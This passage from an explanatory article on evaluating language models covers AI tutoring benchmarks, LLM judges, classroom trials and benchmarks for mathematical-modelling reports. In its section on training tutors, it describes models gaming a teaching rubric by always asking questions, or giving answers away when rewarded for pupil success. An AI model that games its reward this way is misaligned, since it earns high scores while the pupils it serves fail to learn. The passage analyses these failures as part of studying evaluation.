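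Microsoft, whose researchers worked on ADeLe, says the method can estimate performance on tasks that are new to a model. Kearns found that a related method, which estimates several abilities while accounting for model size, predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than existing methods based on size. The improvement over a simple average may be modest. In Zhu's study, which used factors instead of demand levels, adding information beyond the average raised the explained variance only from 77% to 81%.

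Demand levels also can't cover what the rubrics and items leave out. The people in the Oxford study failed because they didn't know which symptoms to mention. An assessor that rated the full written description would probably have predicted success, as the models' results did. To predict the failure, it would have needed items in which a user tells the model too little.

### Choosing with a general score or a domain test

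A general score is most useful for choosing between models whose scores are far apart. Suppose Zhu's 77% held for a new job, and the prediction errors were independent and followed a bell curve. A model 1.5 standard deviations ahead on the general score would then be better at the job about 97% of the time. A model 0.3 standard deviations ahead would be better about 65% of the time, which is not much better than chance for an expensive decision.

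A general score is enough for many low-stakes decisions. If someone wants help drafting emails, reads every draft and can switch models tomorrow, choosing the wrong model does little harm. A general score is also enough for drawing up a shortlist, where the buyer only has to avoid dropping the best model.

A domain-specific test is more useful when the leading candidates are close, when the job needs something general benchmarks don't cover, or when the buyer has to know whether any model is good enough. The test should use the complete product, and should include the people who will work with it if they affect the result. A company can rerun the test each time its supplier changes the model. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products, and 63% had little confidence that model updates were improving their products.

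A domain test can be worse than a general score if it is too small. Some fields in AlphaEval have 11 tasks. If a model either passes or fails each of 11 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 15 points. A general average over thousands of items might well pick the better model more often, even though none of the items come from the job.

A new test may also measure only what existing benchmarks already do. Zhu suggests that its makers first remove the effect of release date and check whether the test is still distinct from those benchmarks, then check whether several factors predict its scores better than a single average does. A test that fails both checks mostly measures general progress. These checks need scores from many models, which a single school or company won't have. A school choosing a tutor could instead use a general score to shortlist three or four models, then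 have its teachers judge how each responds to real pupils' mistakes.

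## Education: testing whether a model can teach

Teachers have to agree on what makes a good response to a pupil's mistake before they can judge how an AI tutor responds. A test can measure whether the model knows the subject, whether it knows how to teach, whether it teaches well in a conversation, or whether the pupil learns anything. Schools want tutors so that pupils will learn, but learning is by far the most expensive of the four to measure.

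### One wrong sum, two replies

Suppose a pupil writes 3/4 + 1/2 = 4/6. The correct answer is 5/4. The pupil has added the top numbers to get 4 and the bottom numbers to get 6.

Tutor A replies, "Not quite. A half is the same as 2/4, and 3/4 + 2/4 = 5/4." Tutor B replies, "You added the tops and then the bottoms. Let's see if that works. You started with 3/4 and added a half. Should the total be more or less than 1? And is 4/6 more or less than 1?"

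Exact match gives A full marks. It gives B nothing, because B never states the answer, and a program that takes the last number in a reply would read B's answer as 1. A teaching rubric reverses the order:

| Criterion | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctness:** states the right answer | 1 | 0 |
| **Teaching:** recognises that there is a mistake | 1 | 1 |
| Shows where the mistake is | 0 | 1 |
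| Leaves the answer for the pupil to find | 0 | 1 |
| Offers guidance | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the pupil something to do next | 0 | 1 |
| **Teaching total** | 2 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The marks are invented, but the teaching criteria resemble those in published tests. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) lists mistake identification, answer revelation and actionability (whether the pupil can act on the reply) among the usual criteria.

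Neither score shows whether the pupil learned to add fractions. To find out, a teacher could ask the pupil to solve 2/3 + 1/6 the next day, with no tutor available. A pupil who still adds the numerators and denominators separately will write 3/9 instead of 5/6.

B's reply is also not best for every pupil. A pupil who has been stuck for ten minutes may learn more from A's worked answer than from another question. A rubric that scores one reply at a time can't take into account how long a pupil has been stuck. The 2026 study of student impasses found no earlier work on whether a tutor that withholds answers changes its help when a pupil stays stuck.

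### Exams for pupils and exams for teachers

Leading models correctly give the sum as 5/4. Subject knowledge is less certain in the small models that a school might run on its own computers to keep pupils' data private. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that anyone can download. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions to fit US science standards. After three other models checked them, 1,078 middle school questions and 1,150 high school questions remained. Several of the smaller models did well, and size did not consistently predict the score.

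One of the nine, OSS-120b, was also on the panel. The researchers dropped any question on which the panel disagreed, so a question that OSS-120b misunderstood was less likely to remain in the test. This may have raised the model's score a little.

The best-known test of whether a model knows how to teach is the Pedagogy Benchmark, which Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*. They extracted 9,978 multiple-choice questions from 192 exams that Chile's education ministry set for teachers between 2017 and 2023. An expert in teaching removed duplicates and unsuitable questions, leaving 920 general questions and 223 on special educational needs and disability.

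In one item, preschool children are learning to communicate the properties of natural objects, and the model must choose the child who has met the goal. One child draws stones of different sizes and another collects leaves. The correct choice is the girl who rubs some seeds in her hands and says "Prickly", because only she communicates a property of something natural. Answering this takes some understanding of assessment rather than knowledge of seeds.

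The 97 models that Lelièvre and colleagues tested scored between 28% and 89% on the general questions. With four options per question, the guessing formula given earlier implies that the weakest model knew about 4% of the answers and the strongest about 85%. However, the HSE Institute of Education's *Pioneering Psychometrics-Based Assessment of Large Language Models in Education* reports that GPT-4 scored only 39.2% on a Russian-language multiple-choice test of pedagogy. A score on one country's exam is therefore not a measure of pedagogy in general.

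Chile decides teachers' careers using both the exam result and a portfolio of their teaching, presumably because some people know the theory but teach badly. The same may be true of a model, which could pick B's reply from a list of four and still answer like A when a pupil types 4/6.

### Replies to a pupil's mistake

Several benchmarks score what a model writes to a pupil. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones in a synthesis of research up to August 2026.

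Maurya and colleagues (2025) merged earlier lists of criteria into a common taxonomy of teaching abilities. Their benchmark, MRBench, contains replies to pupils' maths mistakes, and people labelled each reply on every dimension of the taxonomy. The BEA 2025 shared task, a competition for research teams, used similar labelled replies to test whether software can do the labelling. Given the pupil's 4/6 and B's reply, a system would have to judge, for example, whether the reply identifies the mistake. Adak and colleagues conclude from the results that automatic assessment of teaching is still imperfect.

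MathTutorBench sets open-ended tutoring tasks in mathematics and uses a trained scoring model to rate the replies. Its most important finding is that skill at teaching does not rise with skill at solving problems. A school that chose a tutor by its mathematics score could therefore get a model that teaches poorly.

EduBench, which covers the work of both pupils and teachers, is harder to classify. De Souza, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?*, think it lacks a focus on how a model teaches. Schroeder and colleagues describe it as testing, among other things, whether a model follows principles of good teaching. Both descriptions may be fair, because a benchmark can include a criterion about teaching even if most of its items test other work. A language model wrote the tasks, so they also reflect how that model portrays classrooms.

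According to de Souza and colleagues, MRBench and MathTutorBench both use stored conversations and score a single reply, so they can't test how a model handles what the pupil says next. To test longer conversations, the researchers had six judges play beginners learning the programming language C with ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The judges asked each model to teach by examples, by explanations and analogies, or by the Socratic method, which guides a learner through questions.

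When teaching by example, the model should solve a related exercise instead of the pupil's own. If the exercise asks for the average of four numbers, the model might show a program that adds two numbers. The three models behaved similarly when they taught by example or by explanation. They differed more with the Socratic method, where the opening instructions also mattered more. This is a reason to test a tutor with the exact instructions that pupils will use, since another teacher's wording might make the same model a worse tutor.

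### How ELMES+ builds its rubrics

A rubric for adding fractions is of little use for a history lesson, and experts can't write a separate one for every combination of subject, age and task. *ELMES+* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that writes the rubrics, with people supplying only the starting dimensions. After at least 70 interviews with education experts, the team chose four dimensions and gave each a weight: teaching method (0.4), adapting to the learner (0.3), stimulating creativity (0.2) and conveying values (0.1).

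For each scenario, the software then works in a loop:

1. A language model turns the four dimensions into detailed criteria, each with an example of good and bad work.
2. It generates sample questions and answers for the scenario, with different kinds of learner.
3. A judge model scores the answers and explains its marks.
4. The software rewrites criteria that are too strict, too lenient or unable to separate good answers from bad ones. It also changes the instructions that produced the lowest-scoring samples.

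Scores could rise in such a loop just because the criteria have become easier. To detect this, the software keeps some early samples and rescores them with each later rubric. A large change in their scores means the standard has changed. The software can also return to an earlier version if a change makes the results worse.

Edu-330 has 330 scenarios, covering 11 subjects, 3 age bands and 10 kinds of task, with over 1,000 detailed criteria. When six models were tested on 66 of the scenarios, their scores differed most in creativity and values and less in teaching method. But the strongest models scored close together, so Liu, Lu and colleagues had experts write four harder scenarios by hand. Eleven experts then graded four models' answers without knowing which model had written each one.

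DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.26 out of 5 for explaining knowledge but only 2.76 for guided tutoring. One would expect this gap from a model that answers pupils the way A does, and an average score would hide it.

The overall ranking is less certain. Liu, Lu and colleagues report that InnoSpark, a model specialised for education, had the best average, 3.98 against 3.92 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, a plain average of the four scenario scores puts Gemini ahead, at 4.11 against 3.99, so these results don't give a school enough reason to choose InnoSpark.

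The criteria in ELMES+ may not describe good teaching. The loop makes criteria better at separating answers, but a criterion can do this well while measuring something trivial, such as whether a reply mentions the pupil's hobby. The examples and the choice of dimensions partly guard against this. Teachers can also edit the rubrics, and according to Liu, Lu and colleagues they usually finish after two or three rounds.

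### Where LLM judges and teachers disagree

Liu, Lu and colleagues also had four language models grade the answers to the expert-written scenarios. The models broadly agreed with the experts on which tutors were better, but some gave much higher scores than others. GPT-4.1 was lenient and gave one set of answers a perfect 5.0, while Claude 4 Sonnet was strict, especially when grading guided tutoring.

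The most interesting disagreement between the human experts and the model judges was over guided tutoring in which Gemini 2.5 Pro misread the problem but otherwise taught well. The experts gave it low marks for relevance but an average of 3.94 on the other teaching criteria. Most of the model judges lowered its scores on those criteria too because of the error. Their scores are little help to a teacher who wants to know whether the tutor's questions were good, though a tutor that confidently explains the wrong problem can also do real harm.

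Gemini scored its own work 4.01, which Liu, Lu and colleagues call severe self-preference. That is only 0.07 above the experts' score, and the main problem is that Gemini apparently missed the error, whereas the experts noticed it and still gave credit for the teaching.

Repeated marks from one model judge varied much less than the human experts' marks, with a variance of about 0.01 against 0.11 to 0.45. Liu, Lu and colleagues count this as an advantage, but ten runs of one model are more like ten marks from the same teacher than one mark each from eleven teachers. Showing the judges some answers that experts had already scored was more useful, bringing their average marks about 30% closer to the experts'.

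The disagreement also affects the writing of test questions. The panel of three models had approved every remaining item in Schroeder and colleagues' science benchmark as accurate and in line with the standards, but a former science teacher who reviewed items found that they did not fit the standards perfectly. Adak and colleagues report that LLM judges fail to reproduce human labels on some teaching dimensions when assessing replies to pupils. LLM judges that agree with humans on whether a reply gives away the answer, which is easy to see, may therefore still disagree with them on whether its guidance is good.

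### Trials with pupils

A trial of learning randomly assigns pupils to work with or without an AI tutor, then tests them all without it. If pupils had the tutor during the test, it could do the work that the test is supposed to measure.

The best-known trial to find harm took place in Turkey with nearly a thousand high school students. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave some of them a plain chat interface to GPT-4 during maths practice. Others got a version with teachers' input that offered hints and held back answers, and a control group had only textbooks and notes. The table compares the two AI groups with the control group:

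| | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% higher | About the same |

An evaluator using only practice grades would have ranked both AI groups above the control group and expected the largest gain in a group that showed none. Bastani and colleagues think students used the plain chatbot as a crutch. A pupil who gets A's reply twenty times hands in twenty correct sums and may still write 3/9 in the exam. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who had used AI were too optimistic about their learning, so asking them would not have revealed the problem either.

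Ordinary chatbots sometimes help students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations) than those who weren't on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), and their unaided essays were better too.

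The two results may differ because the tasks differed. In Turkey, students practised solving problems, and a chatbot that solves the problems removes that practice. The undergraduates had to understand a text, and most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had AI write the essay lost their advantage when they wrote unaided. That fits the Turkish result, but it is weak evidence. If half of the students were allowed AI and 70% of those used it, the 9% of users who had it write the essay come to about seven people, and they chose for themselves how to use it.

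Some more structured tools have done well over short periods. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics skills* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) found gains of 17% from ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% from practice without help, among 274 participants. Gains from human tutors' hints did not differ significantly from those from ChatGPT's. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, in five UK secondary schools. Human tutors checked each of its messages before sending it, and approved the vast majority unchanged. According to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, pupils who had worked with LearnLM solved 66% of problems on later, harder topics, compared with 61% after help from human tutors alone and 56% after fixed hints.

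The pupils in these studies were already in sessions where they received help. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied what happens when a tutor is merely available. Over two school years, they randomly assigned whole year groups in 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy, an online practice site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during remedial maths sessions. Khanmigo asks questions and withholds answers, much as B does. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Human tutoring programmes raise scores by about 0.3 on average, but they cost much more than this programme's $15 per pupil per year.

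Even that small gain may not be due to the AI, because pupils gain about as much from Khan Academy practice without a tutor. Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. A typical pupil who wrote 4/6 would have carried on without asking for help, so the quality of the tutor's reply would not have mattered.

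An AI reading tutor had the same problem. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a trial in which pupils were supposed to use the tutor for two 30-minute sessions a week, some alone and others with a trained helper. LA School Report found that average use was about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

A trial has to compare the same software with and without AI to isolate what the AI contributes. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils and a practice program called NUMI. Pupils with the AI tutor got through fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. The program also required some pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Among these pupils, those with AI scored about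 three percentage points higher a week later on a question of a type they had practised, but no higher on the corresponding type they had not practised.

The three-point gain was only marginally significant, and the study measured several outcomes for several groups, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Philip Oreopoulos, who led the study, told FutureEd that it offers "at least some hints" of positive value compared with no AI.

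Adak and colleagues describe another trial, in which learning improved without any change in the tutor's replies. All the pupils in a five-month high school Python course had the same AI tutor, but for some of them the software also chose the order and difficulty of the exercises. Those pupils did better in the final exam, which they took without help. A rubric that scores replies would have given both versions the same score.

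Evidence of this kind is still rare. Adak and colleagues sorted 88 studies of AI tutors by the strongest claim about learners that each one supports:

| Strongest evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Quality of a component or a single response | 12 |
| Quality of the teaching | 49 |
| Effects on the task or on the pupil's behaviour | 17 |
| Learning, measured in people | 9 |
| Learning that lasts or carries over to new material | 1 |

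The count is incomplete, since the 88 studies include neither the Turkish trial nor the LearnLM trial. Some of the studies, such as those that built a simulated pupil, were also not meant to show learning. But even among the 62 studies of a tutor with an explicit teaching strategy, only ten measured what people learned. Adak and colleagues conclude that AI tutors can teach, depending on how they are designed, whether pupils engage with them and what they are compared with. The trials support that conclusion but do not show how long the gains last.

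### How a teaching score can rise without learning

Developers now train models to teach, often by rewarding replies that score well on a rubric. Adak and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to tutoring to argue that this training may not help pupils.

Suppose a developer trains a tutoring model with the five-point rubric used for the fractions example. The model writes many replies to each mistake, an LLM judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common. Questions score well and answers score badly, so the model learns to ask a question every time. When a pupil has never heard of common denominators, it asks what they notice about the bottom numbers, then asks the same thing in other words. Each reply scores five out of five, but the pupil gives up and closes the window.

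Rewarding success on the task causes the opposite problem. If the tutor earns points when the pupil gets the sum right, its easiest method is to give the answer away. Adak and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated pupils in which pushing for immediate success made tutors reveal more solutions, while stricter teaching rules led pupils to solve fewer problems in the short term. A reward based on later learning would be closer to the goal, but it arrives weeks later and doesn't show which of a hundred replies helped.

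Training takes far more conversations than real pupils can supply, so developers usually have a language model play the pupil. Because this model can already add fractions, it may act confused and then give the correct answer, 5/4, after one vague hint. The tutor then gets credit for progress that a child would not have made. If related models play the pupil and the judge, the tutor may simply learn what scores well with that family of models. Comparisons have found that simulated pupils differ from real ones in the errors they make, how they converse and how they learn.

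Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *OmniEdu* how close training data can be to test data. They trained models on about 70,000 examples, some from sets called LongTutor-Synthetic and TutorBench-v6, and tested them on benchmarks that included LongTutor and TutorBench. The largest model won 78.74% of its comparisons on the part of MathTutorBench that tests scaffolding, temporary support that lets a pupil do the next step.

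Liang and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test items, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the higher scores. The models were still trained on the style of reply that such tests reward. This may well have made them better tutors, and the training also improved their scores on school subjects. However, a benchmark score can't show whether a model has learned to help pupils or only to write replies that a judge considers helpful. Adak and colleagues recommend checking trained tutors with independent judges, human ratings and pupils who try to get the answer out of the tutor. They think any claim about learning needs evidence from real learners.

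### Slow trials and short tests

One objection to such trials is that the product has changed before the results appear. The October 2026 version of Contractor and Reyes' paper reports on GPT-4o, which several generations of models have since replaced. Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically in January 2026, while Oreopoulos and Low's trial was still running. After the trial, it released a broader redesign because pupils had not been asking for help. A school that adopts Khanmigo today therefore gets a different version from the one tested.

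This is a serious problem for findings about how well a tutor explains, since newer models probably explain better. Findings about how pupils use a tutor should last longer. A more capable model still doesn't help pupils who never write to it, and pupils can rely on it even more to do their homework, because it gets more of the answers right. The new Khanmigo may solve the problem of low use, but only another trial can show whether pupils also learn more.

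Trials can also be faster. The NUMI trial took one lesson of practice and a short test a week later, and the program assigned pupils to a version when they logged in. The LearnLM trial randomly assigned each tutoring session and measured learning with the practice questions that followed, so the researchers did not have to wait for exams. A school district could repeat a trial like that whenever its supplier changes the model, but it would learn little about what pupils remember at the end of the year.

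In the meantime, short tests can rule out some tutors. A school could collect 50 pieces of its own pupils' work, including 3/4 + 1/2 = 4/6, and check whether the tutor can solve each problem, find any error and respond without giving the answer. Some of the work should be correct, since a tutor that always finds a mistake would otherwise pass. A tester should also write "just tell me the answer" a few times, and play a pupil who is still stuck after three hints and needs a worked example. A tutor that fails these checks is unlikely to teach fractions well, and one that passes is worth trying with pupils.

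Researchers could make short tests more informative by checking whether their scores predict learning. The closest evidence comes from Tutor CoPilot, a tool that suggests replies to human tutors. Stanford SCALE reports that in a trial with 1,000 elementary school pupils, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. Their tutors also asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, the habits that separate B from A. The trial does not prove that those habits caused the gain, because the tool may also have improved the tutors' explanations. To test that, researchers would need to randomly assign pupils to tutors like A and B and give them all 2/3 + 1/6 a week later.

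## Mathematical modelling: grading the whole report

When a team advises a town on where to put its defibrillators, nobody has an answer key. A grader has to decide whether the assumptions are sensible, whether the equations fit the town, and whether the council can rely on the plan. Mathematics teachers faced this problem long before language models existed, and many of them use a description of the work called the modelling cycle. The version by the education researchers Werner Blum and Dominik Leiß has seven steps, which might go like this for the defibrillators:

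1. Understand the situation. Someone collapses, and a passer-by runs for the nearest defibrillator.
2. Simplify it. The team assumes that people run at 3 metres per second, and ignores stairs and locked doors.
3. Turn it into mathematics. Each defibrillator serves a circle around it, and the circles should contain as many residents as possible.
4. Do the mathematics. A computer searches for the 12 best positions.
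5. Translate the result back. A pair of coordinates becomes the entrance of the railway station.
6. Check the plan against the town. If the station closes at night, the team has to change its assumptions and go round again.
7. Explain the plan to the council.

A GSM8K item such as the café problem mostly requires turning a story into arithmetic and calculating the answer. The problem's writer has already made the assumptions, and nobody checks the answer against a real café.

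### Correct mathematics and a bad plan

Suppose the team wants a defibrillator to reach the patient within three minutes. At 3 metres per second, a runner covers 540 metres in that time, so the team draws a circle with a radius of 540 metres around each defibrillator. Each circle covers 0.92 square kilometres, so 12 that don't overlap cover 11 square kilometres.

All these calculations are right, but the passer-by starts at the patient and has to run there and back. The radius should be 270 metres, so the 12 circles cover only 2.7 square kilometres. The team has promised the council four times the coverage it will get. Timing one run through the town would have revealed the mistake.

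A program that checks the calculations would give this team full marks. It would mark down a team that remembered the return trip but got the final total wrong by a tenth, even though the second team's report would be much more useful to the council.

In an early study, *Mathematical Modelling Abilities of Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Spreitzer, Straser and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version with extra instructions on modelling tasks of varying complexity and openness. Researchers have since turned to modelling contests, in which a system must produce a complete report.

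### ModelingBench and ModelingJudge

*ModelingAgent* (Qian, Du and colleagues, May 2025) introduced ModelingBench, a set of 68 problems from contests for school pupils and undergraduates run by COMAP, an American mathematics education organisation. One problem, from 2013, closely resembles the defibrillator problem. The task is to place ambulances so that they can reach as many people as possible within eight minutes. The researchers left out problems that relied on physical measurements, unclear images or hard-to-find data. Systems may search the web and run code, as human teams may.

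GPT-4o grades the reports in a set-up called ModelingJudge. It plays four roles: a modelling expert, a data expert and two experts in the problem's subject, such as an environmental scientist for a problem about forests. It grades the quality of the solution once in each role, and the four marks are averaged. Structure and completeness get a single mark each.

| | Best AI system | Prize-winning human reports |
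|---|---|---|
| Structure | 88.75 | 96.30 |
| Completeness | 87.95 | 98.83 |
| Modelling | 92.11 | 80.32 |
| Use of data | 76.18 | 76.36 |
| Analysis | 74.86 | 85.31 |
| Innovativeness | 74.65 | 70.65 |
| Average | 82.42 | 84.63 |

The best system was the researchers' own ModelingAgent, running on the model DeepSeek-Chat. It divides the work among four agents, and a fifth scores their drafts and suggests improvements. DeepSeek-Chat scored 63.57 with tools but without this division of labour, and 56.14 with no tools.

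The judge seems to have graded generously, which makes the two-point gap weaker evidence that the system is nearly as good as a prize-winning team. Under the judge's instructions for grading the modelling, most solutions should score between 0.25 and 0.50 on each aspect. ModelingAgent averaged 92.11 out of 100 and the human teams 80.32, both far above that range, so the scale evidently did not work as intended, at least for the better reports.

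The four experts are also the same model with different instructions, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. Qian and colleagues explain in the version published in November 2025 that the roles are meant to direct the judge's attention, not to supply real expertise. They also based both ModelingJudge and the agent that criticises drafts on the published comments of contest judges. ModelingAgent could therefore revise its reports against criteria much like those used to grade them, while the simpler systems could not.

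As a partial check on ModelingJudge, twelve volunteers, most of whom had taken part in modelling contests, ranked solutions without knowing who or what had written them. When all the solutions came from ModelingAgent running on different models, the volunteers put QwQ-32B first 50% of the time and DeepSeek-Chat, which ModelingJudge ranked highest, first only 4% of the time. Qian and colleagues acknowledge some discrepancies but consider the judge well aligned with human preferences overall. Its rankings agreed with the volunteers' on the weakest models, but its choice of the best one looks unreliable.

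The readers also compared human solutions with ones from ModelingAgent running on GPT-4o. They ranked ModelingAgent first 46% of the time and the human team first 42% of the time, although ModelingJudge had scored the human reports more than 11 points higher. These percentages would fit a total of 24 rankings, and the difference would then be a single vote. Each volunteer spent about ten minutes on the whole exercise, so they had time to notice clear writing but could hardly have checked a mathematical model.

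Qian and colleagues report that ModelingAgent fooled readers more than half the time. The readers picked the human solution out of four, so random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. If readers were wrong only slightly more than half the time, they could often recognise the human work.

### MM-Bench's fixed rubric

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MM-Agent*, published a similar benchmark in the same month. MM-Bench has 111 problems from COMAP's undergraduate contests, 32 of which they used for testing. They score every report from 1 to 10 under the same four headings:

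- analysis of the problem
- rigour of the modelling
- practicality and scientific soundness
- analysis of the results and of possible bias

MM-Agent, running on DeepSeek-R1, averaged 8.85 on the problems from 2021 to 2024, compared with 7.91 for prize-winning human teams. The paper describes this as an improvement of 11.88% over human experts, at a cost of $0.88 per problem with GPT-4o. However, the four scores listed for the GPT-4o version average 8.47, an improvement of only 7%.

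One of the four headings, practicality and scientific soundness, hardly separates good reports from bad ones. Every system scored between 8.48 and 9.06 on it, and the human teams scored 8.79. GPT-4o on its own scored 8.48, even though its 3.86 for rigour was by far the lowest score in the comparison. A mathematical model built with so little rigour is unlikely to be almost as scientifically sound as a prize-winning one. The heading is probably so broad that any fluent report does well.

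Contest judges placed two undergraduate teams that used MM-Agent as an assistant in the top 2% of 27,456 teams in COMAP's 2025 contests. This makes it plausible that the system is useful, but the students' work can't be separated from the system's.

Other researchers have kept using MM-Bench. *Sci-Mind* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports the share of problems on which a system's code runs and returns a valid output. A program can measure this share without judging quality, and good writing can't raise it.

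### Criteria written for each problem

The most detailed study so far is from April 2026. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We?*, collected 97 problems from China's Postgraduate Mathematical Contest in Modeling, where only 1% to 1.5% of participants win gold medals. They argue that a fixed rubric mainly measures how well a report is presented, because the same headings have to suit every problem. Their method produces a separate set of criteria for each one:

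1. A language model divides the problem into subtasks, and experts correct the division until it covers everything the problem requires.
2. For each subtask, a language model writes criteria for seven stages of the work, usually three to five per stage. Experts check these too.
3. A language model grades the report on each criterion, citing evidence from the text. Anything the report doesn't state counts as missing.
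4. The marks are averaged over the stages of each subtask, and then over the subtasks.

One of the problems is about tracking moving targets by radar. The data give each target's distance, two angles and the time of the observation, and they come from several radars that don't measure at the same moments. The problem has four subtasks: convert the measurements into positions, estimate how each target is moving, work out which observation belongs to which target, and predict where the targets will go. For the first subtask, the criteria include these:

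| Stage | What the report should do |
|---|---|
| Problem identification | Recognise that every position needs an estimate of its uncertainty |
| Problem formulation | Convert the radar's angles to the convention its formulas use |
| Assumption development | State whether measurement errors are independent of each other |
| Model construction | Include a method for observations made at different times |
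| Model solving | Check how accurate its approximations are |
| Code implementation | Provide code that carries out the conversion, with tests |
| Result analysis | Examine whether the calculated uncertainties are plausible |

The stages resemble Blum and Leiß's steps. The main differences are that code has its own stage, that interpreting and checking the results are combined, and that there are no marks for explaining the plan to others.

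The criterion about angles shows why it helps to write criteria for a specific problem. Compass bearings run clockwise from north, whereas the usual trigonometric formulas measure angles anticlockwise from east. If a team puts a bearing of 90 degrees into those formulas without converting it, a target due east appears due north. The trigonometry is correct, so a judge asked only about "rigour" could easily miss the error, while one told to look for the conversion is more likely to notice that it is missing.

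How a report treats uncertainty matters just as much. At 100 kilometres, an angular error of a tenth of a degree shifts a target's estimated position about 175 metres sideways, while the measured distance may be accurate to within a few metres. If the report treats the error as equal in all directions, the later subtasks use the wrong range of possible positions, and even an excellent prediction method can't recover the lost information.

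### How well the scores agree with experts

Liu, Huang and colleagues tested the method by comparing its scores with those of human experts. They used the intraclass correlation (ICC), which takes into account differences in the level of scores as well as in their ranking. The new method reached an ICC of 0.673, while a generic rubric based on MM-Bench's four headings reached 0.012, which is practically no agreement.

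The experts were two doctoral candidates and one master's student in mathematics, all of whom had won medals in modelling contests. They know the contests well, but three people from similar backgrounds are a small sample of expert opinion.

A bigger concern is that the experts scored the reports with the same criteria as the machine. Suppose a report describes an excellent model but contains no code. Both the experts and the machine must give it very low marks for code, so they agree. The generic rubric has no heading for code, so even a perfect grader using it would score the report higher than the experts did. Part of the difference between 0.673 and 0.012 therefore arises because the generic rubric's criteria differ from the experts'.

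Lenient scoring also lowers the generic rubric's ICC. Most of the rubric's scores were between 6.5 and 8.5. If experts gave three reports 4, 5 and 6 points and a generic rubric gave them 7.5, 8 and 8.5, both would rank the reports in the same order, but the ICC would be only about 0.10. So an ICC of 0.012 does not show that the generic rubric ranks reports at random.

The result is good evidence that a machine can apply detailed criteria roughly as a trained student would. This is useful because people would take a very long time to grade 97 problems stage by stage. The result is weaker evidence that the criteria capture what makes a report good. To test that, experts could rank the reports as contest judges do, without the criteria, and the researchers could compare both methods with that ranking.

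### Good at understanding, poor at execution

Liu, Huang and colleagues then used the criteria to grade reports by several models, including two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's o4-mini. Scores were highest for identifying and formulating the problem and fell in later stages. According to the study's introduction, models scored 4 to 6 out of 10 on assumptions, model construction and solving, and 2 to 3 on code and on checking the results. The results section reports only that scores for solving, code and result analysis often fell to about 5 or below, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

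Among Qwen models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the larger ones understood problems better but scored almost the same as the smaller ones on the later stages.

For every subtask that scored below 8 at a given stage, the researchers had a language model sort the judge's comments into types of fault. A subtask could have several faults. The table gives the range across four models.

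| Stage | A common fault | A rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Not checked: 67–74% | Unrealistic: 0–1% |
| Model construction | Incomplete structure: 46–81% | Contradicts the assumptions: 0–6% |
| Model solving | No solution that can be checked: 36–59% | Unsuitable method: 1–3% |
| Code | Results can't be reproduced: 72–76% | Doesn't match the model: 0–1% |
| Result analysis | No validation or comparison: 54–62% | Misses the goal: 1–5% |

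These figures come from the study's tables, which sometimes differ from its text. For example, the text reports unchecked assumptions at 78% to 83%, and it describes missing derivations as the main fault in model construction, although the table puts them at 9% to 21%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues conclude that models have reasonable ideas but don't carry them out properly, and that they rarely return to earlier stages of the modelling cycle to repair a weakness. For instance, a model might assume that all radar errors are independent and fail to revisit that assumption when its predictions are poor.

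This explanation is plausible, but the grading method is biased towards it. A judge that has to treat everything unstated as missing will find many things missing, but it may lack the knowledge of radar or medicine needed to tell that an assumption is unrealistic. Bad ideas could therefore be more common than the table suggests.

### What the low scores for code mean

The judge reads the report and doesn't run any code. A model could write a correct program, run it, and still get a low mark for code because it left the program out of the report. Code that looks convincing could also get a high mark even if it would crash when run.

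How the reports were produced also matters. To make the comparison fair, every model followed the same fixed procedure, solving the subtasks one after another before the answers were combined into a report. Liu, Huang and colleagues adapted this procedure from MM-Agent, which writes and runs code, but they describe their own version only as prompting a model to solve each subtask. If the models could run little or no code, they could hardly have produced reproducible results or corrected failed programs. The low scores would then be partly due to the procedure, much as MathArena's limit on tool use lowered scores on its programming problems.

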